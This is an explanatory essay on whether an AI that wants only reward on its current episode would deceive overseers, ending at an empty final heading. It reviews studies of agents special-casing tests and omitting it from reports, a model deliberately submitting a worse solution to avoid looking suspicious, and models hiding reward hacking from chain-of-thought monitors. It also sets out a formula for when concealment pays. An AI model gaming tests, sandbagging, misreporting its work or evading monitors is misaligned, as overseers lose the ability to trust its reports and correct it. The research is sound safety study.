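# Would an AI That Wants Only Reward on the Current Episode Deceive Its Overseers?

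## Episodes, reward and overseers

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring process turns the attempt into a number (the reward), and the training software then adjusts the model so that whatever earned a high number becomes more likely. Such training could produce a model that pursues the number itself rather than the work that the number should measure. Safety researchers disagree about how a model like that would behave, and one part of the disagreement concerns a model with a very short horizon: it wants a high reward on the task it is doing now and has no plans for anything afterwards. Would that model deceive the people and programs that check its work? ("Wants" is shorthand for how the model chooses. It takes the action that it expects to bring more reward, whatever else is or isn't going on inside it.)

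The clearest case comes from coding. A developer asks an AI agent, a model that can edit files and run commands on its own, to write a function that checks whether a number is prime. The developer also supplies tests, but one of them wrongly requires the function to return "not prime" for 7, so no correct function can pass them all. The agent could leave that test failing and point out the mistake. Or it could write a correct function and then make every test pass by adding a line that returns "not prime" whenever the input is 7. Adding the line is special-casing the tests, which means writing code that returns the answers needed to pass them without solving the general problem. It is also reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. After adding the line, the agent could tell the developer that the tests pass only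 because of a line that makes the function wrong, or it could truthfully say that the tests pass and not mention the line.

AI agents sometimes cheat to pass tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests for existing programming problems to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. With one expected answer changed, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on real software projects and 2.9% of those based on short algorithm puzzles. When GPT-5 could stop and flag a task for a human, its cheating on software tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, but the same option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

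*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran the puzzle version on newer models and also examined what the agents disclosed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks, every time by special-casing, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180. In the 52 runs where Sonnet or Opus cheated, neither model mentioned the special case unprompted, even when the instructions warned that an AI reviewer would read the transcript. Ghosh then continued the same conversations, adding only a request for a final report, and the models named the special case in all 55 of the study's cheating runs (three came from a smaller model, Haiku 5.5). In one report, the model explained that the tests passed "only because I hard-coded one test input".

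### From reward to behaviour

The grader is the process that assigns the score. For a coding agent, it may be just the test suite. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) argue in *SpecBench* that oversight comes to depend on the tests anyway, because agents now write more code than any developer can review. They gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel, and compared their results on visible and hidden tests. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, which combined the same features the way a real user would. The gap was wider for smaller models. Some of it could come from ordinary bugs, but whatever the cause, a grader that runs only the visible tests would give full reward to software that doesn't fully work.

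Training also needs a rule for which actions get the credit. In the simplest version, policy-gradient training, the update strengthens each action in proportion to its *return*, the sum of the rewards that arrive from that step on:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Language models usually get a single reward at the end. When they do and γ is 1, every action has the same return. Suppose the coding agent takes thirty steps, adds its special case at step 12, writes its closing message at step 30 and receives a reward of 1. All thirty steps get the same credit, so the update strengthens the special case, the honest debugging around it and the closing message, regardless of what the message said.

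*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. An episode need not match one conversation. If developers train a model to review its own work and confess to any hacks, and they reward the confession separately, then the confession is a separate episode even though it is in the same transcript. Several transcripts can also make up one episode if they earn one reward together. So it matters a good deal whether the coding agent's closing message shares a reward with the code, because that determines whether they belong to the same episode.

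Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), the source of much of this vocabulary, defines the end of an episode as the point in time beyond which training doesn't penalise the model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. Carlsmith warns that developers may call some natural-looking unit "an episode" and wrongly assume that the incentives stop there. In his example, the developers call a day an episode, and each day an agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. He cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which simple agents trained with policy gradients learned to take the point, while Q-learning, another standard algorithm, sometimes produced agents that gave the points away about 90% of the time.

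An episode can be long. An agent that works on a project for a month and gets one score at the end has a month-long episode, and it can make plans that span the whole month.

### Where an overseer can look

An overseer is any person or system that checks the model's work. Examples are the grader, an auditor who reads the code a month later, and a monitor, which is a system that looks for misconduct and whose verdict may or may not count towards the reward. Overseers can read only the final output, the actions that led to it and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts.

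Hiding in the final output means submitting something that looks like an honest solution. The agent might disguise the special case as ordinary logic, or report only that "all tests pass". Ghosh's agents didn't disguise their special cases, which were plain enough that a second language model, acting as judge, caught all 55. Fixed rules applied to the agents' recorded actions and file changes caught only 27, partly because some of the special cases contained no value copied from the tests.

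Actions are the files the agent opens, the commands it runs and the edits it makes. An agent can hide a telltale action by keeping it out of the record or making it look routine. Ghosh tried to tempt Sonnet to act off the record by offering a command shell falsely labelled as unrecorded. None of the cheating moved there, but only four cheats were left to move, so the result is weak evidence. A record of actions can also make honest behaviour look deceptive. In a pilot with a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, a label based on actions alone marked nine runs as false claims of success because the model had edited a contradictory test and then declared the task done. The model had disclosed the edit in all nine reports.

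A model can hide an intention from its chain of thought by leaving it out of the text while still acting on it. If it doesn't, the reasoning can reveal a deception that the output conceals. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recounts a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. The model had obtained the correct answers without permission, and it submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An overseer who saw only the submission would have seen a decent but imperfect solution. Ghosh did not see Sonnet's reasoning, because Anthropic's interface omits the reasoning text by default.

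Deception can be defined as conduct that produces a false belief in the overseer *because* that belief raises reward. For an automated grader such as a test suite, which has no beliefs, a wrong verdict takes the place of the false belief. Deception in this sense requires neither malice nor a long plan, but it excludes honest mistakes and conduct that misleads somebody by accident.

A developer who sees every test pass and hears nothing more from Sonnet will probably believe, falsely, that the function works. The "because" is much harder to establish. Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no visible text during these runs, so their silence about the special case may not have been deliberate. Every run also disclosed the special case when Ghosh asked, which is evidence against a settled policy of concealment but doesn't rule out a policy of saying nothing until somebody asks.

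The definition also distinguishes reward hacking from concealing it. If an agent special-cases a test and says so in the first sentence of its message, it has still hacked the reward, but anyone who reads the message knows about the special-casing.

### Reward seekers, schemers and the rest

Agents trained with the same line of code could have very different motives. Carlsmith first sorts models by whether they game their training. A training-gamer understands the process that trains it and aims to do well by that process's standards. Cotra had already described a model that is "playing the training game" in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022). Such a model makes its behaviour look as desirable as possible to its developers while knowingly disregarding their intent wherever it conflicts with reward.

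Carlsmith then asks why a model would game training. Some models would want reward for its own sake, like an employee who loves getting a good performance review. He calls these reward-on-the-episode seekers, which means the same as "within-episode reward seekers". Such a model chooses actions for the reward they bring on the current episode and values nothing after it. Other models would want reward for what it leads to. A schemer, as he uses the term, does well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs, so it must have a beyond-episode goal, one whose fulfilment depends on what happens after the episode ends. Training can produce such goals without directly rewarding them. For example, a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes might learn to want as many gold coins as possible, with no time limit.

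Models that aren't gaming their training pursue something other than the reward process. They may pursue exactly what the developers reward, or something close to it, such as anything gold when only coins earn points.

In the broken prime test, a model that simply wants correct code has no reason to add the special case and will probably report the bad test. A within-episode reward seeker adds the special case if it expects a pass to earn more reward than a complaint. A schemer may add it too, because high scores are how it gets through training. Training may also have left a model with a rote habit of hardcoding the answers to faulty tests, which Redwood Research distinguishes from reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues similarly note that a model can reliably do what earns reward without representing the reward at all. They count it as reward-seeking only to the extent that its beliefs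 about the grader guide what it does.

These are idealised types. Carlsmith expects real models to mix the motives, and Højmark and colleagues think the same model may seek reward on coding tasks but behave quite differently in ordinary chat. It is also unclear whether training produces reward seekers at all. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely, but that alone doesn't determine what goal, if any, the model ends up with. Carlsmith accepts this objection but still thinks reward-seeking is a natural guess, because a model with that goal would earn high reward.

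### What a hidden hack is evidence of

A model that cares only about reward on the current episode can still deceive its overseers if doing so increases that reward. People often read deception by an AI as a sign of long-term plans, partly because much of the literature uses "deceptive alignment" specifically for a model that behaves well in training so that its goals survive to be pursued later. Carlsmith avoids the phrase because readers tend to assume that a model that is pretending is also scheming.

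It matters to developers whether a model is a reward seeker or a schemer. Suppose that no AI could seize control from humans for at least six months. A reward seeker whose episode lasts two weeks gains nothing by helping with a takeover attempt, and Carlsmith points out that it would have an incentive to expose other AIs' plans if doing so earned reward within those two weeks. A schemer might start preparing for the takeover now. The reward seeker should also be easier to identify, at least in principle, because developers can truthfully offer it reward for revealing its motives.

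How far a hidden hack helps to tell the two apart depends on how often each would hide one. In odds form, with H for the observation that a model hid a hack:

P(schemer | H) / P(seeker | H) = [P(H | schemer) / P(H | seeker)] × [P(schemer) / P(seeker)]

If, to use invented numbers, schemers hide their hacks 90% of the time and within-episode reward seekers hide theirs 1% of the time, finding one hidden hack multiplies the odds that the model is a schemer rather than a reward seeker by 90. If the reward seekers hide theirs 80% of the time, it multiplies those odds by only about 1.1. The developers would still have caught the model deceiving them, but they would have learned almost nothing about whether it was planning past the end of the episode.

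## Why hiding a hack can raise reward on the same episode

A within-episode reward seeker has no use for a good reputation next month. If it hides a hack, the hiding has to pay off in the reward it is about to get. The argument that this will often happen has five premises:

1. The model wants a high reward on the current episode.
2. It knows that an overseer may check its work.
3. It believes that detection would lower its reward on this episode.
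4. It can make detection less likely at small cost.
5. No honest course would earn it more.

If all five are true, the model hides the hack. None of them involves anything that happens after the episode, so the argument applies even to a model with no long-term plans.

Carlsmith argues more generally that a model that games its training has to seem aligned whenever its reward depends on seeming aligned. He takes an example from the journalist Kelsey Piper, in which developers ask a model whether it wants to help humans. It could answer with a cheerful yes, or with a rambling admission that it wants lots of things and that many of them don't help humans. A human rater would plausibly score the cheerful answer higher even if the rambling one were more accurate, so a model that wants a high score gives the cheerful one. This incentive comes from the rater's ordinary preferences, and the example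 involves no hack or dedicated monitor.

### When hiding pays

The last three premises are about amounts, so they can be turned into a condition. Let R be the reward for a hack that no overseer detects and F the reward for a hack that an overseer does detect. Let p be the chance of detection if the model hacks openly and q the chance if it hides the hack, counting only detections that can still change the reward. Hiding costs c, measured in reward, and the best honest course earns H. The model has three courses to compare:

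| Course | Expected reward | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Hack openly | (1 − p)R + pF | 0.4 |
| Hack and hide it | (1 − q)R + qF − c | 0.75 |
| Act honestly | H | 0.2 |

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the condition for hiding a hack rather than leaving it in plain view:

(p − q)(R − F) > c

The left side is the drop in the chance of detection multiplied by the reward that detection would take away. Hiding must also beat honesty:

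(1 − q)R + qF − c > H

The table uses illustrative values for the coding agent whose test suite wrongly requires "not prime" for 7. An undetected special case earns a reward of 1, and a detected one earns 0. A monitor catches 60% of special cases left in the open and 20% of disguised ones, but disguising one reduces the reward by 0.05. If the agent leaves the bad test failing and reports the mistake, it earns 0.2. With these values, the agent hides the special case because doing so has the highest expected reward.

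Now suppose the grader gives a reward of 0.8 for correctly reporting a bad test. The agent reports the mistake, because the hidden hack has an expected reward of only 0.75. But if the agent could find a disguise that the monitor catches only 10% of the time, the hidden hack's expected reward would rise to 0.85, and the agent would go back to hiding the hack.

Economists have long treated crime in much the same way. Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), suggested that a theory of criminal behaviour could extend the usual economic analysis of choice, without special accounts of psychological inadequacy. In the standard formula, which FindLaw reproduces, a person commits an offence if the expected utility, averaged over conviction and escape, is higher than the utility of the income they already have. The formula has a single probability of conviction and no term for the offender's efforts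 to lower it. Sanchirico, in *Detection Avoidance* (2006), objected that the theory largely ignores those efforts, although they make up half the practical problem of law enforcement.

They matter because an offender who can hide responds differently to penalties. Suppose F, the coding agent's reward for a detected hack, starts at 0.9. The agent expects 0.94 from hacking openly and 0.93 from hiding, so it doesn't hide, and the monitor catches it 60% of the time. If the developers then cut F to 0, the agent starts to hide, and the monitor catches it only 20% of the time. Detections fall by two-thirds, but the agent hacks as often as before.

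Langlais's *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence* shows that, for human offenders, more repressive policies can lead to fewer arrests but more crime. Under the condition above, a harsher penalty can reduce detections but not increase hacking, because it never makes a hidden hack worth more. A harsh enough penalty would stop the agent from hacking altogether, but in this example F would have to fall below −2.75.

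If the monitor also catches 60% of disguised hacks, disguising a hack lowers the agent's reward by 0.05 without making it less likely to be caught, so the agent stops hiding. It still hacks because an open hack is worth 0.4 and honesty only 0.2. Detection alone would make honesty the best choice only if the monitor caught more than 80% of open hacks and more than 75% of disguised ones.

### Where the premises can fail

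A model that simply wants correct code doesn't satisfy the first premise. It might still hide a hack out of habit or to serve a later goal, but this argument gives no reason to expect that.

There is some evidence that models reason about reward in roughly the way the argument needs. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, writing for OpenAI in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), studied part of the training that produced the reasoning model o3, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task. In one transcript, the model works out which answers would bring the highest final reward and writes that "we only care about grade for this conversation", which is close to an explicit statement of within-episode reward-seeking. *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* also reports explicit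 reasoning about reward in a model that was about to enter alignment training.

Højmark and colleagues looked for the same thing in o3 checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through training. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. But a remark in a chain of thought doesn't establish a motive. The OpenAI researchers chose their transcripts as illustrations, and they caution that the model's reasoning doesn't directly show why it took misaligned actions.

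Even a model that wants reward may want a different number from the one its developers have in mind. Carlsmith notes that a model could come to care about any of several parts of the reward process, such as the sensor readings, the grader's rating, or the value stored in a database. Suppose the coding agent wants a high score from the test suite, but the developers subtract the monitor's penalty from a separate total that they use for training. Detection then takes away nothing the agent wants, so the third premise is false for this agent, even though the developers think they have given it a reason to fear the monitor.

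The second premise requires only that the model consider the possibility that someone will check its work. It needn't know who will, or be sure that anybody will. If the possibility never occurs to it, it has no reason to hide the hack, and it hacks openly. The o3 transcripts suggest that the possibility does occur to models. Given an impossible coding task, the model wondered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work and whether they would detect its workaround. In another test, the model had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had submitted privately. It reasoned that it could lie because the board couldn't check the copy, then worried that a hidden evaluation might compare the two sets.

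However, awareness of oversight doesn't determine what a model will do. In that second test, reasoning about oversight became more common during training, but the rate of misaligned actions ended up close to where it started.

Developers' choices matter most for the third premise. A warning that an AI reviewer will read the transcript, like the one in Ghosh's experiments, gives the agent a reason to hide a hack only if the agent thinks the reviewer's opinion affects its reward. Developers can create that reason by counting a monitor's verdict towards the reward, as some experimenters have done. They can also create it without an explicit penalty. Carlsmith points out that a model whose goals end with the episode may still pretend to be benign if humans would otherwise shut it down partway through. For example, if a developer sees the special case at step 12 and stops the run at step 15, the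 agent never reaches the tests that would have given it a reward of 1.

A model may also want to hide and be unable to. In another of OpenAI's tests, the instructions told the model not to use code for its calculations. The model noted that there was no penalty for using code and asked itself whether anyone could know. It then realised that the record would contain the code it ran, and decided that it had better comply. In the terms of the condition, it saw no way to get q much below p, and it expected too little from breaking the rule openly. (Whether it would have broken the rule given a way to hide it is a guess, though its reasoning points in that direction.)

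Hiding a hack can have drawbacks for the agent. A disguise may take extra work or make the code more likely to break. In the Claude Mythos case, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution to avoid looking suspicious, and so gave up whatever score the better one would have added. These drawbacks can also grow during an episode. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that a model that has covered up one problem may be motivated to cover up the cover-up, with more to lose from discovery each time. An agent may therefore underestimate the drawbacks when it first decides to hide a hack.

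An agent can earn slightly more reward by not mentioning a hack, because disclosure takes words and some training penalises long answers. In that case c, the reward lost by hiding the hack, is negative, and the agent keeps quiet even if p and q are equal. A model can therefore fail to mention a hack without having estimated anyone's chance of finding it. This is another reason not to infer too much from the silence of Ghosh's agents.

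The incentive to hack also depends on H, the reward for the honest alternative. If the agent can earn a reward near 1 by solving the task properly, it has little to gain by hacking, so hidden hacks should cluster on tasks where honest work earns little reward. Similarly, Redwood Research observes that current models seem particularly prone to misbehave on ambitious or impossible tasks, perhaps because they can't succeed at them without cheating or lying. GPT-5 cheated much less when Zhong and colleagues let it flag a task for a human, as one would expect if flagging raised H. But GPT-5 may simply have used an option that the instructions offered, and the drop was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1, so the experiment only weakly supports an explanation in terms of reward.

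Raising H can encourage a different hack. If a grader gives a reward of 0.8 for reports of bad tests, a reward seeker has a reason to report good tests as bad whenever the real task is hard. To prevent this, the grader has to be able to tell false reports from true ones.

### Detection before and after the reward

A natural objection is that a model that wants only reward on the current episode doesn't care about being caught. Redwood Research uses the term "fitness-seekers" for reward seekers and their close relatives. It argues in an essay on them that a reward seeker might not worry much about detection when it tries to seize control of its reward, partly because it might not care what happens after it succeeds. In its work on the risks of such models, Redwood describes many of them as "too myopic to care about being caught eventually".

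The word "eventually" matters here because both remarks are about detection after the model has received its reward. The objection wrongly applies them to detection beforehand. When the coding agent finishes, the test suite runs, the monitor reads the record, and the training software computes the reward. If the monitor's verdict goes into that computation, it can change the reward from 1 to 0, so an agent that cares only about the reward has a strong reason to hide a hack from the monitor. An auditor who reads the code a month later can't lower that reward.

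With the original numbers, the agent no longer hides the hack if the monitor's verdict arrives after the training software has set the reward. The monitor still detects hacks as well as before, but its detections no longer change the reward, so p and q are both 0. The open hack earns 1 and the hidden hack earns 0.95, because the disguise still reduces the reward by 0.05. If the disguise didn't reduce the reward, both hacks would earn the same amount, and an agent that wants only reward would have no reason to prefer either.

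Developers have little reason to be pleased that the agent has stopped hiding, because it stopped as a result of hacking becoming safe. An honest report worth 0.8 was a better choice than the hidden hack earlier, but it is now a worse choice than an open hack worth 1.

A monitor that takes a week to reach a verdict still detects the hack before the reward if the training software waits for it. Flagging the special case within a second doesn't count as detection before the reward if the flags go only to a security team. If developers go back and change rewards, the boundary between detection before and after the reward moves again, and Carlsmith warns that this could in effect lengthen the episode.

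An agent can also mislead people it never thought about. Suppose it disguises a special case as ordinary logic because the monitor's verdict counts towards the reward. The disguise is still in the code when an auditor reads it a month later, and it may well fool the auditor too.

### What happens when the model is wrong

The agent acts on its own estimates of p, q and the rest, and these can be wrong. Højmark and colleagues showed how much such beliefs can matter. They took a late o3 checkpoint that had not yet had any safety training, and trained two copies of it on invented documents such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. For the other, they described the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

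The copy trained to believe that the grader rewards completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy trained to believe that the grader rewards honesty. At an earlier checkpoint the gap was much smaller, 40% against 24%. The training documents were fictional, so the difference came from the models' beliefs rather than any real change in scoring. The documents may also have had side effects, since both sets made the earlier checkpoint break promises much less often than usual, probably by making honesty more prominent. The experiment measured broken promises rather than concealment, so it supports the claim that beliefs about the grader affect behavior but doesn't show that the model would hide what it did.

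The two mistakes that matter most for a coding agent are about whether the monitor's verdict affects its reward. If the agent wrongly believes that it does, it disguises the special case unnecessarily and earns 0.95 instead of 1. If the agent wrongly believes that it doesn't, it leaves the special case in the open and earns 0.4 on average, when hiding it would have earned 0.75.

Højmark and colleagues expect continued training to reduce mistakes of this kind. With these illustrative numbers, though, correcting the second mistake gains seven times as much reward as correcting the first, so an agent that has made both would tend to finish training inclined to hide when in doubt.

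Even a small doubt can lead the agent to hide a hack. Suppose the developers truthfully say that the verdict has no effect on the reward, but the agent thinks there is a probability r that they are lying or mistaken. Hiding reduces its chance of losing the reward by 0.4r but otherwise lowers its expected reward by 0.05, so it hides whenever r is above 1/8. To stop the agent from hiding, developers have to remove the verdict from the reward and convince the agent that they have done so.

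A model can also know that it is being tested but misjudge what earns reward. OpenAI gives the example of a safety evaluation in which the right response is to refuse a dangerous instruction. A model could recognise that this is a safety evaluation and still conclude that it will score well by following every instruction.

### Acting in deployment as if in training

Once developers release a model to users, there may be no reward for it to seek, and it is not obvious what a model that wants only reward would do then. But sometimes there will still be a reward. Carlsmith generally assumes that developers continue with online training, in which they sample the model's conversations with users, score them and use the scores to update the model. The model usually can't know which conversations they will sample.

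Let s be the model's estimate of the chance that the current conversation will earn a reward. If it doesn't, every option earns nothing, so the expected reward from each option is multiplied by s. With the coding agent's original numbers and s at 1%, the expected reward is 0.004 for an open hack, 0.0075 for a hidden hack and 0.002 for honesty. The amounts are tiny, but their order hasn't changed. As long as s is above zero and the model expects the same kind of checks as in training, an agent that wants only reward will hide the special case from a paying customer, just as it would have in training.

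Carlsmith draws a related distinction between caring about the reward the model will actually receive and caring about the reward it would receive if the developers selected the episode for scoring. In the example, both goals lead to the same choice. They lead to different choices when the model can influence the selection, because only a model that cares about actual reward has a reason to try to get its episode into the training data.

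Real models probably have other motives too, so the size of s does matter for them. If the agent also cares a little about the customer, that motive may be far too weak to outweigh an expected gain of 0.55 from hiding the hack rather than reporting the bad test, but it could easily outweigh a gain of 0.0055. Redwood Research describes two possibilities. Some models would act as if they were in training no matter how strong the evidence against it. Others would give reward less weight as they became more confident that they were in deployment, and would act more on their other motives, good or bad.

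Training arguably favours models that always act as if they are in training. A model that relaxes when it thinks it is in deployment will sometimes mistake training for deployment, and it will lose reward each time. But Redwood Research adds that this pressure may be weak. If nothing in training looks as much like deployment as real deployment does, a model that would relax only in real deployment never loses reward for it.

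After manual review, OpenAI's researchers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, the company's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two rates aren't comparable. The model didn't show that it knew it was in deployment in any of the confirmed cases. This fits the idea that models sometimes act as though a grader were present, but the numbers are very small and cover only reasoning that the models wrote down.

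If a model becomes certain that no reward is coming, s is zero and all three courses of action have zero expected reward, so the argument doesn't predict what the model will do. Redwood Research thinks the model might fall back on other drives or start reflecting on what it wants, with results that are hard to predict.

A model may also conclude too readily that nobody is watching. OpenAI's researchers describe a model that works in a setting where data retention is sensitive and might infer that a monitor is less likely to read logs of its actions later. If it had been behaving well only because of the monitor, it could start to misbehave, and the monitor would catch it if the inference was wrong. A reward seeker that still expected a score from the tests, but no longer expected anyone to read its code, would add the special case without hiding it.

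## Hidden reward hacking when a monitor's verdict counts towards reward

Suppose a developer knows that the coding agent sometimes special-cases tests, and responds by adding a monitor to the reward. The training software now computes

reward = task score + λ × monitor score

The monitor score is high when the monitor finds nothing suspicious, and λ sets how much the score counts towards the reward. An honest solution now earns more than a hack that the monitor flags. But a hack that the monitor misses passes the tests and gets a high monitor score, so it earns the same reward as an honest solution, and training reinforces both.

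On hard tasks, undetected hacks can get all of the reinforcement. Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model makes several attempts at the same problem and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem it can't solve honestly, and each attempt earns one point for passing the tests and one for not being flagged by the monitor. Two attempts are honest failures and six are hacks, of which the monitor flags four. The honest failures and the flagged hacks earn one point each, and the two undetected hacks earn two each. The average is 1.25, so training strengthens only the undetected hacks.

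*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) describes OpenAI's March 2025 finding that models under strong pressure from a chain-of-thought monitor could keep hacking while their reasoning stopped showing it, which is called obfuscated reward hacking. The paper also summarises work by Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), who distinguish cases by whether the rewards for reasoning agree with, are independent of, or conflict with the rewards for output. When they conflict, unwanted behaviour can persist while the model stops discussing it. The developer's monitor creates such a conflict if the tests give reward for hacking and the monitor penalises reasoning about it.

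### Three loopholes and four rewards

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, compared training with and without a monitor in the reward. They used three environments, each with a known loophole:

- **MBPP** is a set of basic Python problems. The model saw two tests for each problem, and its task score depended only on those, so it could hardcode the answers. A third test, which it didn't see, exposed the hack.
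- **BigMath** is a set of maths questions. The checker accepted the correct answer but also any negative number. The researchers kept only hard questions, which a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters had solved in at most a tenth of its attempts.
- **Lean** is a formal language for mathematics. The model had to translate ordinary mathematical statements into it, and the task score checked only whether the translation compiled. A trivial statement unrelated to the original could therefore get full marks. A language model separately judged whether each translation was faithful.

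The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the Python and maths problems and Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on Lean. Both are small open models with about 7 billion parameters. The monitor was another copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which read the prompt and the chain of thought but not the final output.

The first of the four rewards was the task score alone, and the second added a monitor score for looking clean. The third also paid for reasoning that was informative about the model's output. For a prompt x, reasoning z and output o, the researchers estimated this as

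log π(o | x, z) − log[(1/16) Σ π(o | x, z_k)]

where π is the probability that the model gives to the output and the sum runs over the reasoning from sixteen attempts at the same problem. The value is high when an attempt's own reasoning predicts its output much better than the reasoning from the other attempts does. The fourth reward replaced this term with a payment for each correct verdict by the monitor. That requires knowing which attempts are hacks, so it served as a reference point rather than a practical method.

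The table shows results from the end of training, averaged over three runs for MBPP and BigMath and two for Lean. Each cell gives the hacking rate, then the monitor's accuracy, which is the share of attempts it classified correctly.

| Reward | MBPP | BigMath | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 95.7%; 92.5% | 99.1%; 31.9% | 85.1%; 16.0% |
| Task and monitor scores | 72.0%; 28.5% | 96.9%; 6.4% | 98.4%; 0.8% |
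| Both scores, plus informative reasoning | 11.9%; 88.9% | 1.3%; 94.3% | 25.8%; 51.2% |
| Both scores, plus correct verdicts | 5.5%; 94.4% | 0.7%; 94.4% | 6.3%; 80.8% |

The comparison is clearest on MBPP. When only the task score counted towards reward, the model hacked almost every time, and its reasoning revealed the hacking. When the monitor's verdict also counted, the model hacked less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then returned to hacking while the monitor increasingly failed to detect it. The monitor's final accuracy was 28.5%, almost exactly the accuracy it would have had by approving every attempt, since 28.0% of attempts weren't hacks.

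Each attempt earned its own reward, and the added term depended only on the monitor's verdict on that attempt. No later reward depended on hiding the reward hacking, so an incentive confined to the episode was enough to make the model hide it.

The monitor helped somewhat on MBPP, where the share of attempts that passed all three tests rose from 3.3% to 25.4%, although results varied considerably between runs. In Lean it made things worse, and the share of faithful translations fell from 13.6% to 0.6%.

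A monitor's verdict gives a model an incentive to hide reward hacking only if the model is rewarded for appearing not to hack. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a scheme that rewards disclosure instead. The researchers give the model a prompt with an added cue that may sway its answer. If the model gives the answer the cue favours and openly cites the cue in its reasoning, it earns 4 points. If it gives that answer without citing the cue, it loses 2.

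### Why hiding doesn't prove a motive

None of this shows that the Qwen models wanted reward or meant to deceive anyone. A model's attempts vary, and training strengthens the ones that pass both the tests and the monitor. After hundreds of steps, hacks that the monitor misses can become common even if the model doesn't know that a monitor exists. Zhou and Tao, who ran a similar experiment, didn't give their model the monitor's score or tell it which monitor they were using. The model could still adapt to the monitor because the rewards affected which attempts training strengthened.

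The models also had help finding some of the hacks. Before reinforcement learning, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned the MBPP model on some examples of test-hacking, and they put hints about negative answers in the BigMath instructions. They wanted the models to explore both honest and hacked solutions. That is reasonable for studying monitors, but it makes the runs poor evidence of what a model would do without that help.

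If deception is conduct that produces a wrong verdict *because* the wrong verdict raises reward, the MBPP runs fit the definition in one sense. Wrong verdicts earned reward, so training made the conduct that produced them more common. This could happen without the model calculating that a wrong verdict would raise its reward. It would take different experiments to tell whether the model hides its reward hacking out of habit or to get reward.

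Hiding raises expected reward when (p − q)(R − F) > c. This condition can still predict what training will favour even if no model ever calculates it, because training tends to reinforce whatever raises average reward.

In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues found that the loss from hiding, c, can be large. They trained models on simple equations and rewarded them for answering correctly while the monitor predicted that they would answer wrongly. A model could not earn the full reward honestly. A model with 3 billion parameters learned to make the monitor predict failure almost every time, but its share of correct answers fell from nearly 100% to about 60%. The 7-billion-parameter model fooled the monitor almost completely while keeping a high task score. Two sizes from one family are weak evidence, but they suggest that larger models may lose less by hiding.

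In a later study, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems under pressure from a monitor, then selected a checkpoint that often hacked and concealed it. It hacked 86.3% of the time, and the monitor flagged only 1.4% of its hacks. The monitor flagged 2.9% of the attempts that weren't hacks, so a flag was, if anything, weak evidence that an attempt was not a hack. Because the researchers chose the checkpoint for its concealment, these figures don't indicate how often training produces such a model.

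### Hiding with no chain of thought

A model can hide a hack without a chain of thought. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to answer without writing any reasoning first. The coding environment let the model overwrite the function that ran the tests. Unlike the MBPP model, it discovered this hack during training, without prompts or examples that pointed to it.

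The researchers penalised the model whenever a monitor flagged its answer. One monitor was a larger language model that read the answer, and another was a probe, a small classifier that detects signs of hacking in the model's internal activations. They ran each set-up with ten different random seeds. Under both monitors, most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the trained models solved far fewer problems than a model trained without the loophole.

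Wong and colleagues then tried artificial monitors that took the correct verdict and randomly reversed it some of the time, which made them 70% or 90% accurate. These suppressed hacking as well as or better than the real monitors, even though the real monitors had been at least as accurate before training. The model can't learn anything from random errors, but a real monitor tends to repeat its mistakes on similar answers, so training can make those answers more common and the monitor less accurate.

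With the 90% artificial monitor, hacking had an expected reward of about 0.8, compared with 1.25 for trying to solve the problem. The 1.25 figure assumes the model solves about 35% of problems and allows for the monitor wrongly flagging some correct answers. Wong and colleagues found that the results with artificial monitors broadly followed this kind of comparison of expected rewards.

They also found less hacking when they included easier problems, both with and without a monitor, which fits the idea that models hack mostly where honest work earns little reward. Harsher or more frequent penalties could suppress hacking but also carried a greater risk of teaching the model to evade the monitor.

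### A good reading with two meanings

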